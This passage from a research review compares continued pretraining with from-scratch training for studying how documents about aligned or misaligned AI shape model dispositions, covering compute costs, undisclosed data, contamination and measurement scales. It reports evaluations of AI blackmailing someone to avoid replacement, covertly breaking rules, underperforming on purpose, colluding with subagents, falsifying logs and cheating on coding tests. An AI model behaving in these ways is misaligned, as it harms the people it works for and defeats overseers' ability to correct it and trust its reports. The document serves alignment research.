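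Bordt and Pawelczyk's from-scratch run also showed how much the effect of early data fades. Benchmark questions whose answers appeared four times in the training data gave an advantage of only about one percentage point at the end, while those that appeared 144 times gave 19 points. Hidden statistical marks in the training data were easier to detect the later they had appeared. Both findings favour an R above 1 for measurements on the base model. The method also spreads the cost of a from-scratch arm over several questions. It is less suitable for studying dispositions because, as Bordt and Pawelczyk warn, experiments aimed at similar behaviours may influence each other, so aligned and misaligned documents about AI could hardly be tested in the same run.

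*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compares mixing code or mathematics into general text during midtraining with switching to the specialised data alone, using models of 70 and 160 million parameters and five seeds. Mixing gave lower loss after fine-tuning, both on the target domain and on general web text. Neither arm had the specialised data from the start, so this is evidence about how to run the late stage. Still, it suggests that continued pretraining without replay would be a poor substitute for training from scratch, where the altered documents are always mixed with ordinary ones.

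Most studies still use only one design and have to guess what the other would have shown. *Rewriting History*, by Nadkarni and colleagues, lists work on how models learn facts, including training from scratch on fictional biographies, continued pretraining on purpose-written documents and insertions partway through pretraining, but these were separate experiments with separate measures. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) added documents about compassion to the finished Llama 3.1 8B model, training a set of small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. It notes that adding the documents late may have amplified their effect, or that the result may be a lower bound on what mixing them in throughout pretraining would achieve. The figures from Tice and colleagues favour the first possibility for a base model, but after post-training they favour neither, provided that the documents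 show the desired behaviour.

### Grades of agreement

The grades below show how well the late design predicted the from-scratch result. "Close" means the same sign and an R near 1, "direction only" means the same sign but a clearly different size, and "contradictory" means opposite signs. "Pattern" means that both designs followed the same rule although the behaviours differed. For Tice and colleagues, the late design is continued pretraining.

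| Study and intervention | Measured on | Transfer ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents | Post-trained models | 0.85 to 1.00; 0.73 to 1.31 on the filtered corpus | Close, one seed per condition |
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents | Base models | 1.16 to 1.23, near the maximum possible | Close, with late training somewhat stronger |
| Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents | Base models | 4.7 on Articles; undefined in practice on Textbook | Direction only |
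| Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents | Post-trained models | Negative under every prompt | Contradictory |
| Tice and colleagues, cost of aligned documents in general ability | Post-trained models | About 0.5 on the average; erratic on single benchmarks | Direction only |
| Korbak and colleagues, preference labels | Base models | Below 1, and lower for shorter late stages | Direction only |
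| Souly and colleagues, poisoned samples | Base models | None: different behaviours | Pattern |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, interference between experiments | Base models | None: effect sizes not compared | Pattern, indirectly |

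## Choosing between a larger continued model and a smaller model trained from scratch

The only study to compare early and late training on documents about AI, by Tice and colleagues, used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They chose to train several weak models rather than fewer capable ones so that they could test more data interventions. Their models can pick one of two described actions, but they can't use tools or work through a long task, so no one can observe how they would behave as agents. For the same money, a researcher could continue pretraining a much larger released model that can act as an agent after post-training, but would have no control over nearly all of its training data.

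### How many continued runs one full run buys

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about four. A model with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens therefore needs

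6 × 6.86×10⁹ × 5.5×10¹¹ ≈ 2.3×10²² operations.

The real figure is somewhat higher. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of exactly this size for *Deep Ignorance*, including the one Tice and colleagues used as a baseline. They measured a factor of 8.32 instead of 6, or 3.1×10²² operations. Most of the difference came from activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, adding roughly one more forward pass. Each H100 ran at 558 trillion operations per second, 56% of its theoretical peak, so a run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000.

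For the larger model, take Nemotron 3 Super, an open model that NVIDIA documents in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model: many of its layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Of its 120.6 billion parameters, about 12 billion are active for any one token. Only active parameters count in the formula, so continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens needs

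6 × 12×10⁹ × 10⁹ = 7.2×10¹⁹ operations.

One full run of the small model buys roughly 300 of these.

| | 6.9B model from scratch | Nemotron 3 Super, continued |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens already in the model | None | 25 trillion |
| Tokens the researcher controls | 550 billion | 1 billion |
| Operations per run | 2.3×10²² | 7.2×10¹⁹ |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53% | 86% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35% | 91% |

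The two models were scored with slightly different prompts, and the small model's scores are for the post-trained baseline, while Nemotron 3 Super's are for the base model. The gaps between the scores are too large for either difference to matter much. Pretraining Nemotron 3 Super from scratch would take about 1.9×10²⁴ operations, more than 80 times as many as the small model took, so nobody with an academic budget can check a continued-pretraining result at that scale by also training the model from scratch.

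Much of the benefit of the 300 runs is that they allow repetition. A from-scratch comparison with one seed needs two full runs, one with the intervention and one without. The same compute is enough for about 600 continued runs, or 100 comparisons with three treated runs and three sham runs each, using three seeds.

The ratio drops from about 300 to about 60 if every run also needs supervised fine-tuning, as any study of assistants requires. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for this stage. Training a model with 12 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes 2.9×10²⁰ operations, four times as many as the continued pretraining. Reinforcement learning would lower the ratio further. The released assistant's agentic ability also depends on post-training. NVIDIA reports a score of 31% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts by searching the web, after reinforcement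 learning in 21 environments on thousands of GPUs. Anyone who alters the base model has to repeat some version of that training or find a way to avoid it.

### Costs missing from the formula

Memory depends on all the parameters, including the inactive ones. With the Adam optimizer, weights, gradients and optimizer state usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. That is 110 gigabytes for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which fits on two H100s, and 1.9 terabytes for Nemotron 3 Super, which needs at least 25 before allowing for any intermediate results. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, the continued run should take 36 GPU-hours, which would be less than five hours on an ordinary eight-GPU server if the model fit on it. Training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights removes most of the memory problem, but it departs further from what pretraining does.

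Training a large mixture-of-experts model also requires heavy communication between GPUs. Each expert layer in Nemotron 3 Super has 512 experts and sends each token to 22 of them, usually on different GPUs, and the results must return before the next layer can start. To reduce this traffic, NVIDIA compressed each token's representation from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it, then used the saving to add more experts. For its long-context stage at the end of pretraining, NVIDIA spread the experts across 64 GPUs. Training on narrow synthetic documents might also route most tokens to the same few experts, leaving other GPUs idle.

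Changing the number format is a smaller complication. NVIDIA pretrained most of the network in a 4-bit format that the H100 does not support in hardware, so many researchers will have to continue in a different one. When NVIDIA experimented with switching to 8 bits late in pretraining, the loss improved but benchmark scores did not. A sham run in the new format controls for the effect of switching.

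None of this reverses the compute comparison. Even if the larger model ran at a quarter of the small one's efficiency, a full run of the small model would still use as much compute as about 75 continued runs of the larger one without post-training. The practical barrier is the minimum cluster size.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the larger-model option in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 without giving its parameter count. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had published, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents. Neither copy's training data included replay of earlier pretraining data. A third copy skipped this stage.

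All three models then went through the same reasoning post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. It included no safety training, because that could have amplified or masked the effect of the documents. Afterwards, the models scored similarly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on competitive programming problems. In the alignment evaluations, each model reasoned before it answered or acted.

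On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out Textbook questions. All three models gave aligned answers much more often than the original misaligned and aligned models, for which OpenAI quotes rates of roughly 60% and 75%.

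The seven chat evaluations included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being, across twelve domains such as health and law. Both matched or beat the model trained without extra documents on every chat evaluation, and beat it by a wide margin on the blackmail and trade-off evaluations.

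One group of agentic tests measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Another group used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The model with aligned documents scored best on Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification, and worst on Long Document Verification. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

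Korbak and colleagues are not sure why misaligned documents sometimes gave better results. They suggest that either kind of document about AI misconduct makes the subject more salient, helping the model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. The chat results fit this idea, but additional training alone could also explain them, since the third model had none. A fourth model, trained on 340 million tokens of ordinary text, would have distinguished between these explanations.

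### What the null result can show

In both studies, late misaligned documents lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions and late aligned documents raised them. The studies disagree about agentic tasks, which Tice and colleagues could not test. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models might have shown the same null result if they had been able to attempt those tasks. This is a good reason to use a larger model and to be cautious about relying on multiple-choice results from small ones.

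Four differences between the studies could still explain why the effect was smaller or absent.

A model that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training OLMo 2 models on mathematical reasoning problems, and accuracy on such problems rose by 45.4 points in the 1-billion-parameter model, 18.2 in the 7-billion one and 7.6 in the 13-billion one. The 7-billion model already solved about 80% of them before this training, so it could gain only about 20 points. High starting scores may likewise have limited the benefit of OpenAI's aligned documents on the multiple-choice questions. But they don't explain why the misaligned documents failed to lower the chat and agentic scores overall, since those scores had plenty of room to fall.

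The dose is a less likely explanation. It was 340 million tokens, about two-thirds of the dose in the original continued runs, and it made up all of the text instead of half. Anthropic obtained a large reduction in agentic misalignment, averaged over four seeds, with only 41 million tokens of documents about a model specification (a written account of how the model should behave). However, Anthropic followed this with fine-tuning on aligned behaviour, and the combination did better than fine-tuning alone at every amount tried. The content of the documents and the training that follows them may matter more than the number of documents.

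Post-training looks like the best supported of the four. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models became more aligned on nearly all the chat evaluations, and this improvement was larger than any difference due to the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effects of midtraining on models of 12 to 110 billion parameters were fragile, and weaker after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning of this kind.

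Scale is the hardest to judge because it changed together with the other three. A larger model with longer pretraining may have learned firmer expectations about AI that 340 million tokens can't shift. Or it may be better at keeping stories about other AI systems separate from its own behavior. The obvious test would be to repeat OpenAI's pipeline on two or three sizes of the same model family.

OpenAI found that adding the documents during continued pretraining had an effect close to zero on agentic tasks, but it didn't measure their effect when training from scratch, so the transfer ratio is unknown. The result therefore doesn't show that the same documents would have had no effect if they had been present throughout pretraining. Korbak and colleagues themselves suggest inserting them earlier. They also trained only one model per condition, so differences on single tests, in either direction,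 may be due to chance.

### Why Geodesic Research stopped running full pretraining

Geodesic Research, the non-profit that ran the 6.9-billion-parameter study, has since moved away from full pretraining runs. It now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, which it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. It gives three reasons for the change. Its results suggested that midtraining "can do the job". Starting from released models also lets it use larger and more capable ones. Finally, researchers at the leading AI companies told it that they can adopt a change to midtraining more easily than one that requires training a new model from scratch.

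Geodesic's stated reasons don't include a lack of compute. It has access to Isambard, a British supercomputer with about 5,000 of Nvidia's GH200 processors, and expects to add a cluster of its own. The main change is that it now wants to know whether midtraining and early fine-tuning can prepare a model to stay aligned through long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. Geodesic is therefore studying the effect of the late intervention itself, C, rather than using continued pretraining as a substitute for training from scratch.

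The first reason holds only for some questions. A group that wants to install good behaviour can reasonably rely on the two designs' close agreement for aligned documents. But the designs gave effects of opposite sign for misaligned documents, which is the relevant result for a group studying how the web's existing stories about dangerous AI have affected today's models.

Developers who continue training a released model also give up control over its earlier data. Nemotron 3 Super's 25 trillion training tokens include text generated by other companies' models and documents in the style of assistant conversations, so the "base" model has already learned something about how assistants behave. A billion new tokens would equal 1/25,000 of that original data. Developers also can't restart NVIDIA's run exactly where it ended, because the base model NVIDIA chose for post-training is a weighted average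 of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens, and no single point in the run had those weights.

Repeating a continued run from one checkpoint with different seeds shows how much the results of training on the last billion tokens vary by chance, but not whether a model from a different pretraining run on the same data would have responded the same way. Even three hundred runs from Nemotron 3 Super are evidence about only one pretrained model, so a few runs on a second, unrelated base model would add more evidence than many more repeats.

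### Many experiments in one from-scratch run

Bordt and Pawelczyk's *Train Once, Answer All* keeps control of all the data and uses less compute per question by putting several experiments in one training run. Their main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with ten experiments in its data, took 15 days on one server with eight H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or under 300 per experiment. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens in total, from 19 million to 1.5 billion each, and most were spread evenly through the run.

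The control took even less compute. The developers of OLMo 2 publish their data and its order, so Bordt and Pawelczyk could give their model the same initial weights and the same batches as the original, apart from the changed text. They followed the original learning rate for 90,000 steps and then lowered it to zero over another 10,000. For the control, they took the developers' own checkpoint at step 90,000 and ran only the final 10,000 steps. A from-scratch comparison built on a fully open model can therefore use the compute of 1.1 runs instead of two. It also avoids a weakness in the study by Tice and colleagues, whose from-scratch models were trained on reshuffled data.

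The method depends on the experiments not affecting one another. Write Yᵢ(S) for the outcome of experiment i when the training data include the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every i and every set T of the other experiments. The effect of experiment i is then simply Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none), and one run and one control are enough to measure all ten.

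Testing every combination of n experiments would require 2ⁿ full training runs, or 1,024 for ten experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead used short continued runs of 100 steps each, a thousandth of the full training, plus one run that combined all the experiments. To see how much the outcomes vary without any intervention, they took 20 readings over 2,000 steps of ordinary training. They counted a change as real only if it fell outside an interval twice as wide as the range of those readings.

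The finding of no interference also held at a second checkpoint much later in training, and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Changing 0.1% of the text instead of 1% gave the same result with smaller effects. Changing 5% slightly raised the loss on ordinary text. In the full run, the ten experiments together barely affected general performance. Accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the control.

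The check is somewhat circular because it uses continued pretraining to predict what happens in a from-scratch run. It would miss interference between two experiments that appears only after billions of tokens of joint training. It also fails for interventions that keep something out of the training data. For example, the memorisation experiment tested whether a model can complete a text word for word when that exact text never appeared in training, which can't be tested with a checkpoint that has already trained on the text.

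For research on dispositions, the larger problem is that models at this price are very weak. After 210 billion tokens, the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 2.4% on GSM8K. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model, with the data scaled up in proportion, would take several weeks on 128 H100s. That is more compute than Tice and colleagues used for each of their models.

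At that size, sharing training runs between research groups becomes attractive. Aligned and misaligned documents about AI would still need separate runs, but each run could also include other groups' experiments on unrelated topics, such as factual learning or privacy. If those experiments are independent of the AI documents, each run can serve as the control for the experiments in the other. Several groups could then split the cost of two full runs and answer perhaps a dozen questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried a small version of this by including an experiment that another group had designed without knowing the details of the other experiments.

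## Choosing a base model when its training data may be undisclosed

Bordt and Pawelczyk could edit a known corpus, but most developers don't publish theirs. Developers of open-weight models release the weights but not the training data, while developers of fully open models also release the data and code, and often the intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are fully open, and the Allen Institute for AI's announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus as other examples.

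Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 of them on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.1. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because public data and code count towards both the classification and the score, so the individual requirements are more informative. Developers adequately reported corpus size for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but did not give the required breakdown by domain or enough information to reconstruct the data for any of them. No release of either kind met the requirement on overlap between training data and test sets.

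A report on an earlier model may not describe the training data of later models in the same family. Meta named Llama 1's data sources and the share of each, but gave no equivalent list for Llama 2 or 3.1. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Researchers should check the documentation for the exact version they plan to use, and rely on an older description only if the developer says it still applies.

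### What undisclosed data does to a result

Suppose a researcher starts two runs from an open-weight checkpoint, one on altered data and one sham run. Both runs inherit the effects of whatever the developer put into the original corpus, so with enough seeds, the difference C between them is an internally valid estimate of what the altered data does to that checkpoint. Undisclosed data puts external validity in doubt, meaning whether the result holds for other models, such as one pretrained on an ordinary web corpus. The checkpoint may already have been trained on the content of the intervention, on its opposite, on the test questions or on assistant-style conversations.

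An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a model's misalignment rate depends only on e, the number of tokens (in millions) of aligned documents about AI in all its training so far:

rate = 10 + 40 × 2^(−e/100) percent.

A researcher continues pretraining two models on 200 million tokens of one type of document. One model has never trained on similar text, but the other's developer had already included 260 million tokens of it without disclosing this.

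| Invented figures | Naive model | Pre-exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tokens in the original data | 0 | 260 million |
| Misalignment rate after the sham run | 50% | 17% |
| Misalignment rate after the treated run | 20% | 12% |
| Effect C | −30 points | −5 points |

Both effects are correct for their own checkpoints. But a researcher who had only the pre-exposed model would conclude that the documents hardly matter, when similar documents had already produced most of the possible effect. The low starting rate of 17% could be a sign of that earlier exposure, but a model could also start there for other reasons. In this example, a proportional measure would give the right answer, because the documents remove 75% of the excess over 10% in both models. That works only because the invented curve has a convenient shape and a known floor, and researchers don't know the shape or the floor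 for a real disposition.

If the original data contained the opposite content, the estimated effect could be too high or too low. A model trained on many stories about deceptive machines has more room to change, but the tendency may also be harder to change.

Any model trained on recent web text has already seen some documents about AI. Tice and colleagues conclude from their results that the natural amount of AI discourse in pretraining data already affects alignment. A base model whose data cutoff falls after they published their synthetic documents may have trained on those too.

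### The same pattern in benchmark scores

Nobody has run the worked example on a disposition, but *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports a very similar result for benchmark scores. It compares 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split into older and newer groups at November 2023, which is about when developers' reports begin to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

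They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more, probably because the newer ones had already been trained for these tasks. The gap between old and new shrank to about half a point on both tests.

Old and new models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the gap by training copies of the older models on the practice material for one pass. These copies outscored the unmodified models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the gaps between the old and new models.

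The format of the questions explained much of the MMLU gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, old and new models did about equally well when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to the text of each answer (a cloze test). When the same questions listed lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. This matters for measuring dispositions because Tice's misalignment tests also list options. A model with little practice with this format may choose mostly by position, which would hide part of an intervention's effect. O'Brien and colleagues added instruction-like data to their midtraining mix to make their models familiar with the test format.

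### Assistant-style text in base models

Many recent base models, like Nemotron 3 Super, have trained on text that resembles post-training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller model in the same family, lists general, scientific and code data of this kind in the pretraining mix. One synthetic set contains 4.3 million difficult science questions, each with a reasoning trace and an answer from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. At 31.7 billion tokens, it is about eight times the size of the whole supervised fine-tuning stage in Tice's study. NVIDIA publishes most of the data, which puts its models between open-weight and fully open.

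Other developers do much the same. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding reasoning and agent data in the final 0.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. That model also started from weights transplanted from its predecessor, so it was shaped by more text than the 12 trillion tokens its developer reports. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that instruction-style data made up 20% of the last 0.4 trillion tokens for Pangu Pro MoE, or about 80 billion tokens. It also reports that nearly 1.5 trillion of Hunyuan-Large's 7 trillion training tokens were synthetic.

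A base model with undisclosed training data may already connect the phrase "AI assistant" with its own way of answering. This could make documents about AI conduct more effective than they would be in an ordinary corpus, or less effective if the habit is already well established, but nobody has measured which.

A fully open model can have the same problem. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix includes instruction-following data and reasoning traces. But a researcher can read that data, count the conversations in it, and start from the checkpoint Ai2 saved before midtraining.

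### Test questions in the training data

The clearest evidence of leaked test questions concerns Qwen2.5, an open-weight family popular in research on reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problem this way on a test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release. The Qwen model's rate was 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and zero on the 2025 AIME.

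Contamination of this kind can make a training method look more effective than it is. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers, the usual approach, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and assigning rewards by coin toss still raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

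Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues argue that the algorithm's limit on the size of each update strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and its answers are right far more often when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the effect to memorised problems. When they trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards gave steady gains, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds the model's general strength as a third possible cause and considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and update limits.

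On all three accounts, the gain depended on what Qwen had learned in pretraining, and a researcher who tested only Qwen would have credited the gain to the rewards. The starting checkpoint can also matter within one model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same outputs with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

### Probing the untouched checkpoint

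Documentation rarely settles what a checkpoint has already learned, so the audit should start by testing the checkpoint itself, before any further training. To probe for names and facts, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, give the model a sentence such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", averaged over several wordings. Before any training on the paper's documents about invented entities, Qwen3-14B gave those entities a 25% chance of being real, and Llama 3.3 70B gave them 39%. Because made-up names can score this high without such training, a score is a sign of exposure only if it is well above the scores of other made-up names.

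For whole documents and test questions, Wu and colleagues' completion test works better. Some endings are easy to guess, so the baseline is the model's completion rate on similar text written after its release. A high completion rate is good evidence of exposure, but a low rate is only weak evidence against it, since a model can learn from paraphrases or from too few copies to recite the text.

A developer can check a base model for assistant habits by asking it plain questions and counting how often it answers and stops, refuses, calls itself an AI assistant or writes a reasoning trace. It is worth trying several prompt layouts, because the layout can change the results. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered its base models' scores on MATH-500. NVIDIA appears to have applied its chat template only in post-training, so habits from the earlier data might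 appear only with a plainer layout. Pythia, whose curated corpus dates from 2020, can show how a model behaves when trained on little assistant-style text.

### Fictional content and new questions

Researchers can avoid some prior exposure by inventing the content. Baines and colleagues invented a trading world in which a model assigns ships to routes and must either maximise profit or follow a charter. Because the world and its rules are new, Baines and colleagues expect no interference from associations learned in pretraining. This is convincing for the charter's clauses, but less so for profit, which is a familiar goal. In one test with reinforcement learning, both the control model and the model trained on the charter ended up preferring profit. The models may have preferred profit from the start, or profit may just be the easier rule to learn.

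Training on fictional content can show how a model learns a rule that was absent from its earlier training data, but not how the web's existing stories about AI have affected it. It can also make a model more likely to treat unrelated fiction as real. After Nutter and colleagues trained the post-trained Qwen3-14B on documents about invented entities, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. When they trained the base model instead and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained one, the figure was 18%. A study with fictional documents should therefore also test whether the model treats unrelated fictional names as real. A control run on documents about a different invented subject would separate the effect of the content from the effect of training on fiction presented as fact.

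The test questions should be new in any case, and stay offline until the study is over. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no corpus could contain in quantity. Tests of dispositions need written scenarios, but these are cheap to produce. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens of synthetic documents. Each question should have both a lettered version and a cloze version. If the intervention has an effect in only one version, it may have changed how the model handles that format rather than its disposition.

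### Repeating the comparison on a fully open model

None of these probes can prove that a checkpoint is naive, so the main comparison should also run on a model with a searchable corpus. Olmo 3 is a reasonable choice because anyone can download its training data, and Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in that data that match a model's output. The loss in ability is moderate at 32 billion parameters. Ai2 reports that the Olmo 3 base model of that size scores 80.5% on GSM8K and 43% on the harder MATH benchmark, compared with 81.1% and 57% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The search should cover the subject of the intervention, its opposite, the test questions and assistant-style conversations. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so researchers should also closely read a sample of documents on the same subject.

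When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers sometimes use open data from another model for replay. Baines and colleagues mixed Olmo 3's midtraining data into their runs on Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. This is practical, but the mix contains instruction data, so every run also trains the model further as an assistant, which may change how strongly it responds to the other training documents.

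If the open-weight and fully open models show effects of similar sign and size, hidden exposure is an unlikely explanation for the result. If they don't, exposure is only one possible cause, because the models also differ in size, architecture and other ways. A researcher can test whether exposure is the cause by deliberately pre-exposing the fully open model, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with their older models. In the invented example, the fully open model would first train on 260 million tokens of similar documents, then repeat the treated and sham runs. If the effect falls from 30 points to about 5, prior exposure is enough to explain the difference between the two models. If it stays near 30, something other than exposure explains the difference.

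## Accounting for dispositions the base model already holds

Even a researcher who knows everything in a base model's training data has to account for the tendencies that data produced. These tendencies set the starting rate of a behavior, which limits how far further training can move it. The model may also return to them once training on the new documents ends. They can also change what the model learns from a document. For example, a story about a machine that lies to its operators might change how one model answers questions about AI assistants, but change only the science fiction that another model writes.

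### Measuring the baseline

Tice and colleagues define a base model's "alignment prior" as the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when prompted to act as a particular character. The baseline therefore depends on the character as well as the wording. Their 45% baseline is an average over eight prompt formats for one character, an AI assistant. A study of this kind should use at least that many formats, calculate the effect within each, and average the results so that differences between formats cancel.

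It also helps to test the model on the same scenarios with other characters, such as a human employee or a robot in a novel. If training on misaligned documents changes only the robot's choices, the model has probably learned how robots behave in fiction.

### Points and log-odds

A fall from 45% to 35% looks twice as large as a fall from 10% to 5%. Whether it is depends on the scale. When a model chooses between two options, it gives each a score, and the difference z between the scores determines the probability p of the misaligned option:

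p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The quantity z is the log-odds. Training that shifts z by a fixed amount changes p a great deal near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. For the two falls,

- 45% to 35%: z goes from −0.20 to −0.62, a change of −0.42
- 10% to 5%: z goes from −2.20 to −2.94, a change of −0.75

On this scale, the second fall is nearly twice as large as the first. The same shift of −0.75 would lower a model from 45% to 28%.

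The choice of scale also affects the transfer ratio R. Tice and colleagues report these base-model results on the questions with matching documents, all starting from 44.7%.

| Documents | Final rate | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | −35.5 | −2.08 |
| Aligned, continued | 0.9% | −43.8 | −4.49 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | +6.1 | +0.24 |
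| Misaligned, continued | 73.5% | +28.8 | +1.23 |

For aligned documents, R is 1.23 when measured in points but 2.2 in log-odds. Measuring in points hid most of the difference between the two designs because a rate can't fall below zero. After post-training, neither rate is close to zero, so the choice of scale hardly matters (R is 0.91 in points and 0.87 in log-odds).

Log-odds, however, magnify noise at the extremes. A rate of 0.9% means the model chose the misaligned option on about 24 of the 2,671 questions. If it had done so on 12, z would have moved by another 0.7. An average rate also mixes questions on which the model is nearly certain with others on which it is close to indifferent, so studies should calculate z for each question from the model's probabilities and then average the z values. They should report both scales, because points are the right measure of how often a model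 misbehaves, while log-odds are usually better for comparing how strongly two interventions shifted models with different baselines.

### Pushing in both directions

When an intervention has little effect, that result alone can't show whether the intervention was weak or the model's rate was already near its limit. Running the opposite intervention from the same checkpoint helps distinguish the two. The baseline misalignment rate was 45%, which left slightly more room to rise than to fall, so a ceiling can't explain why aligned documents throughout training lowered the rate by 36 points while misaligned ones raised it by only 6. Either the baseline tendency was easier to shift toward alignment, or the aligned documents were more persuasive examples.

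Opposite pushes also separate the effect of the content from effects that any documents on the subject would have. Let A and M be the changes in log-odds after aligned and misaligned documents, each measured against the sham run. Then

content effect = (M − A) / 2 and shared effect = (M + A) / 2.

In the post-trained models that had the documents throughout, A was −1.26 and M was −0.38, which gives a content effect of 0.44 and a shared effect of −0.82. On this reading, most of the improvement from aligned documents came from training on documents about AI of either kind. The split assumes that both sets of documents are equally strong, and with one seed per condition, the shared effect may partly reflect an unlucky baseline. But researchers using only aligned documents would have attributed the whole improvement to the documents' content.

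### Resistance and rebound

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University (2024) propose a general reason why late training might not last. They argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that after fine-tuning, a small amount of further training can return them to roughly the behaviour they had after pretraining. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that a model moved further by alignment training returns faster when later training pushes the other way.

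Their argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A compressor that uses a model's predictions needs about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so lowering the training loss also shortens the compressed text. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of limited size that has to handle all its training sets together. They represent each set as a tree of possible token sequences, and assume that the model captures the tree perfectly down to some depth and not at all below it. In the combined tree, each branch has the probability

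p = Σ pᵢ|Dᵢ| / Σ |Dᵢ|,

where pᵢ is its probability in dataset Dᵢ and |Dᵢ| is the size of that dataset. A pretraining set D₁ that is thousands of times larger than an alignment set D₂ therefore dominates the average.

Now add a third, small dataset D₃, such as a later user's fine-tuning data. Write k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem is that

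dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

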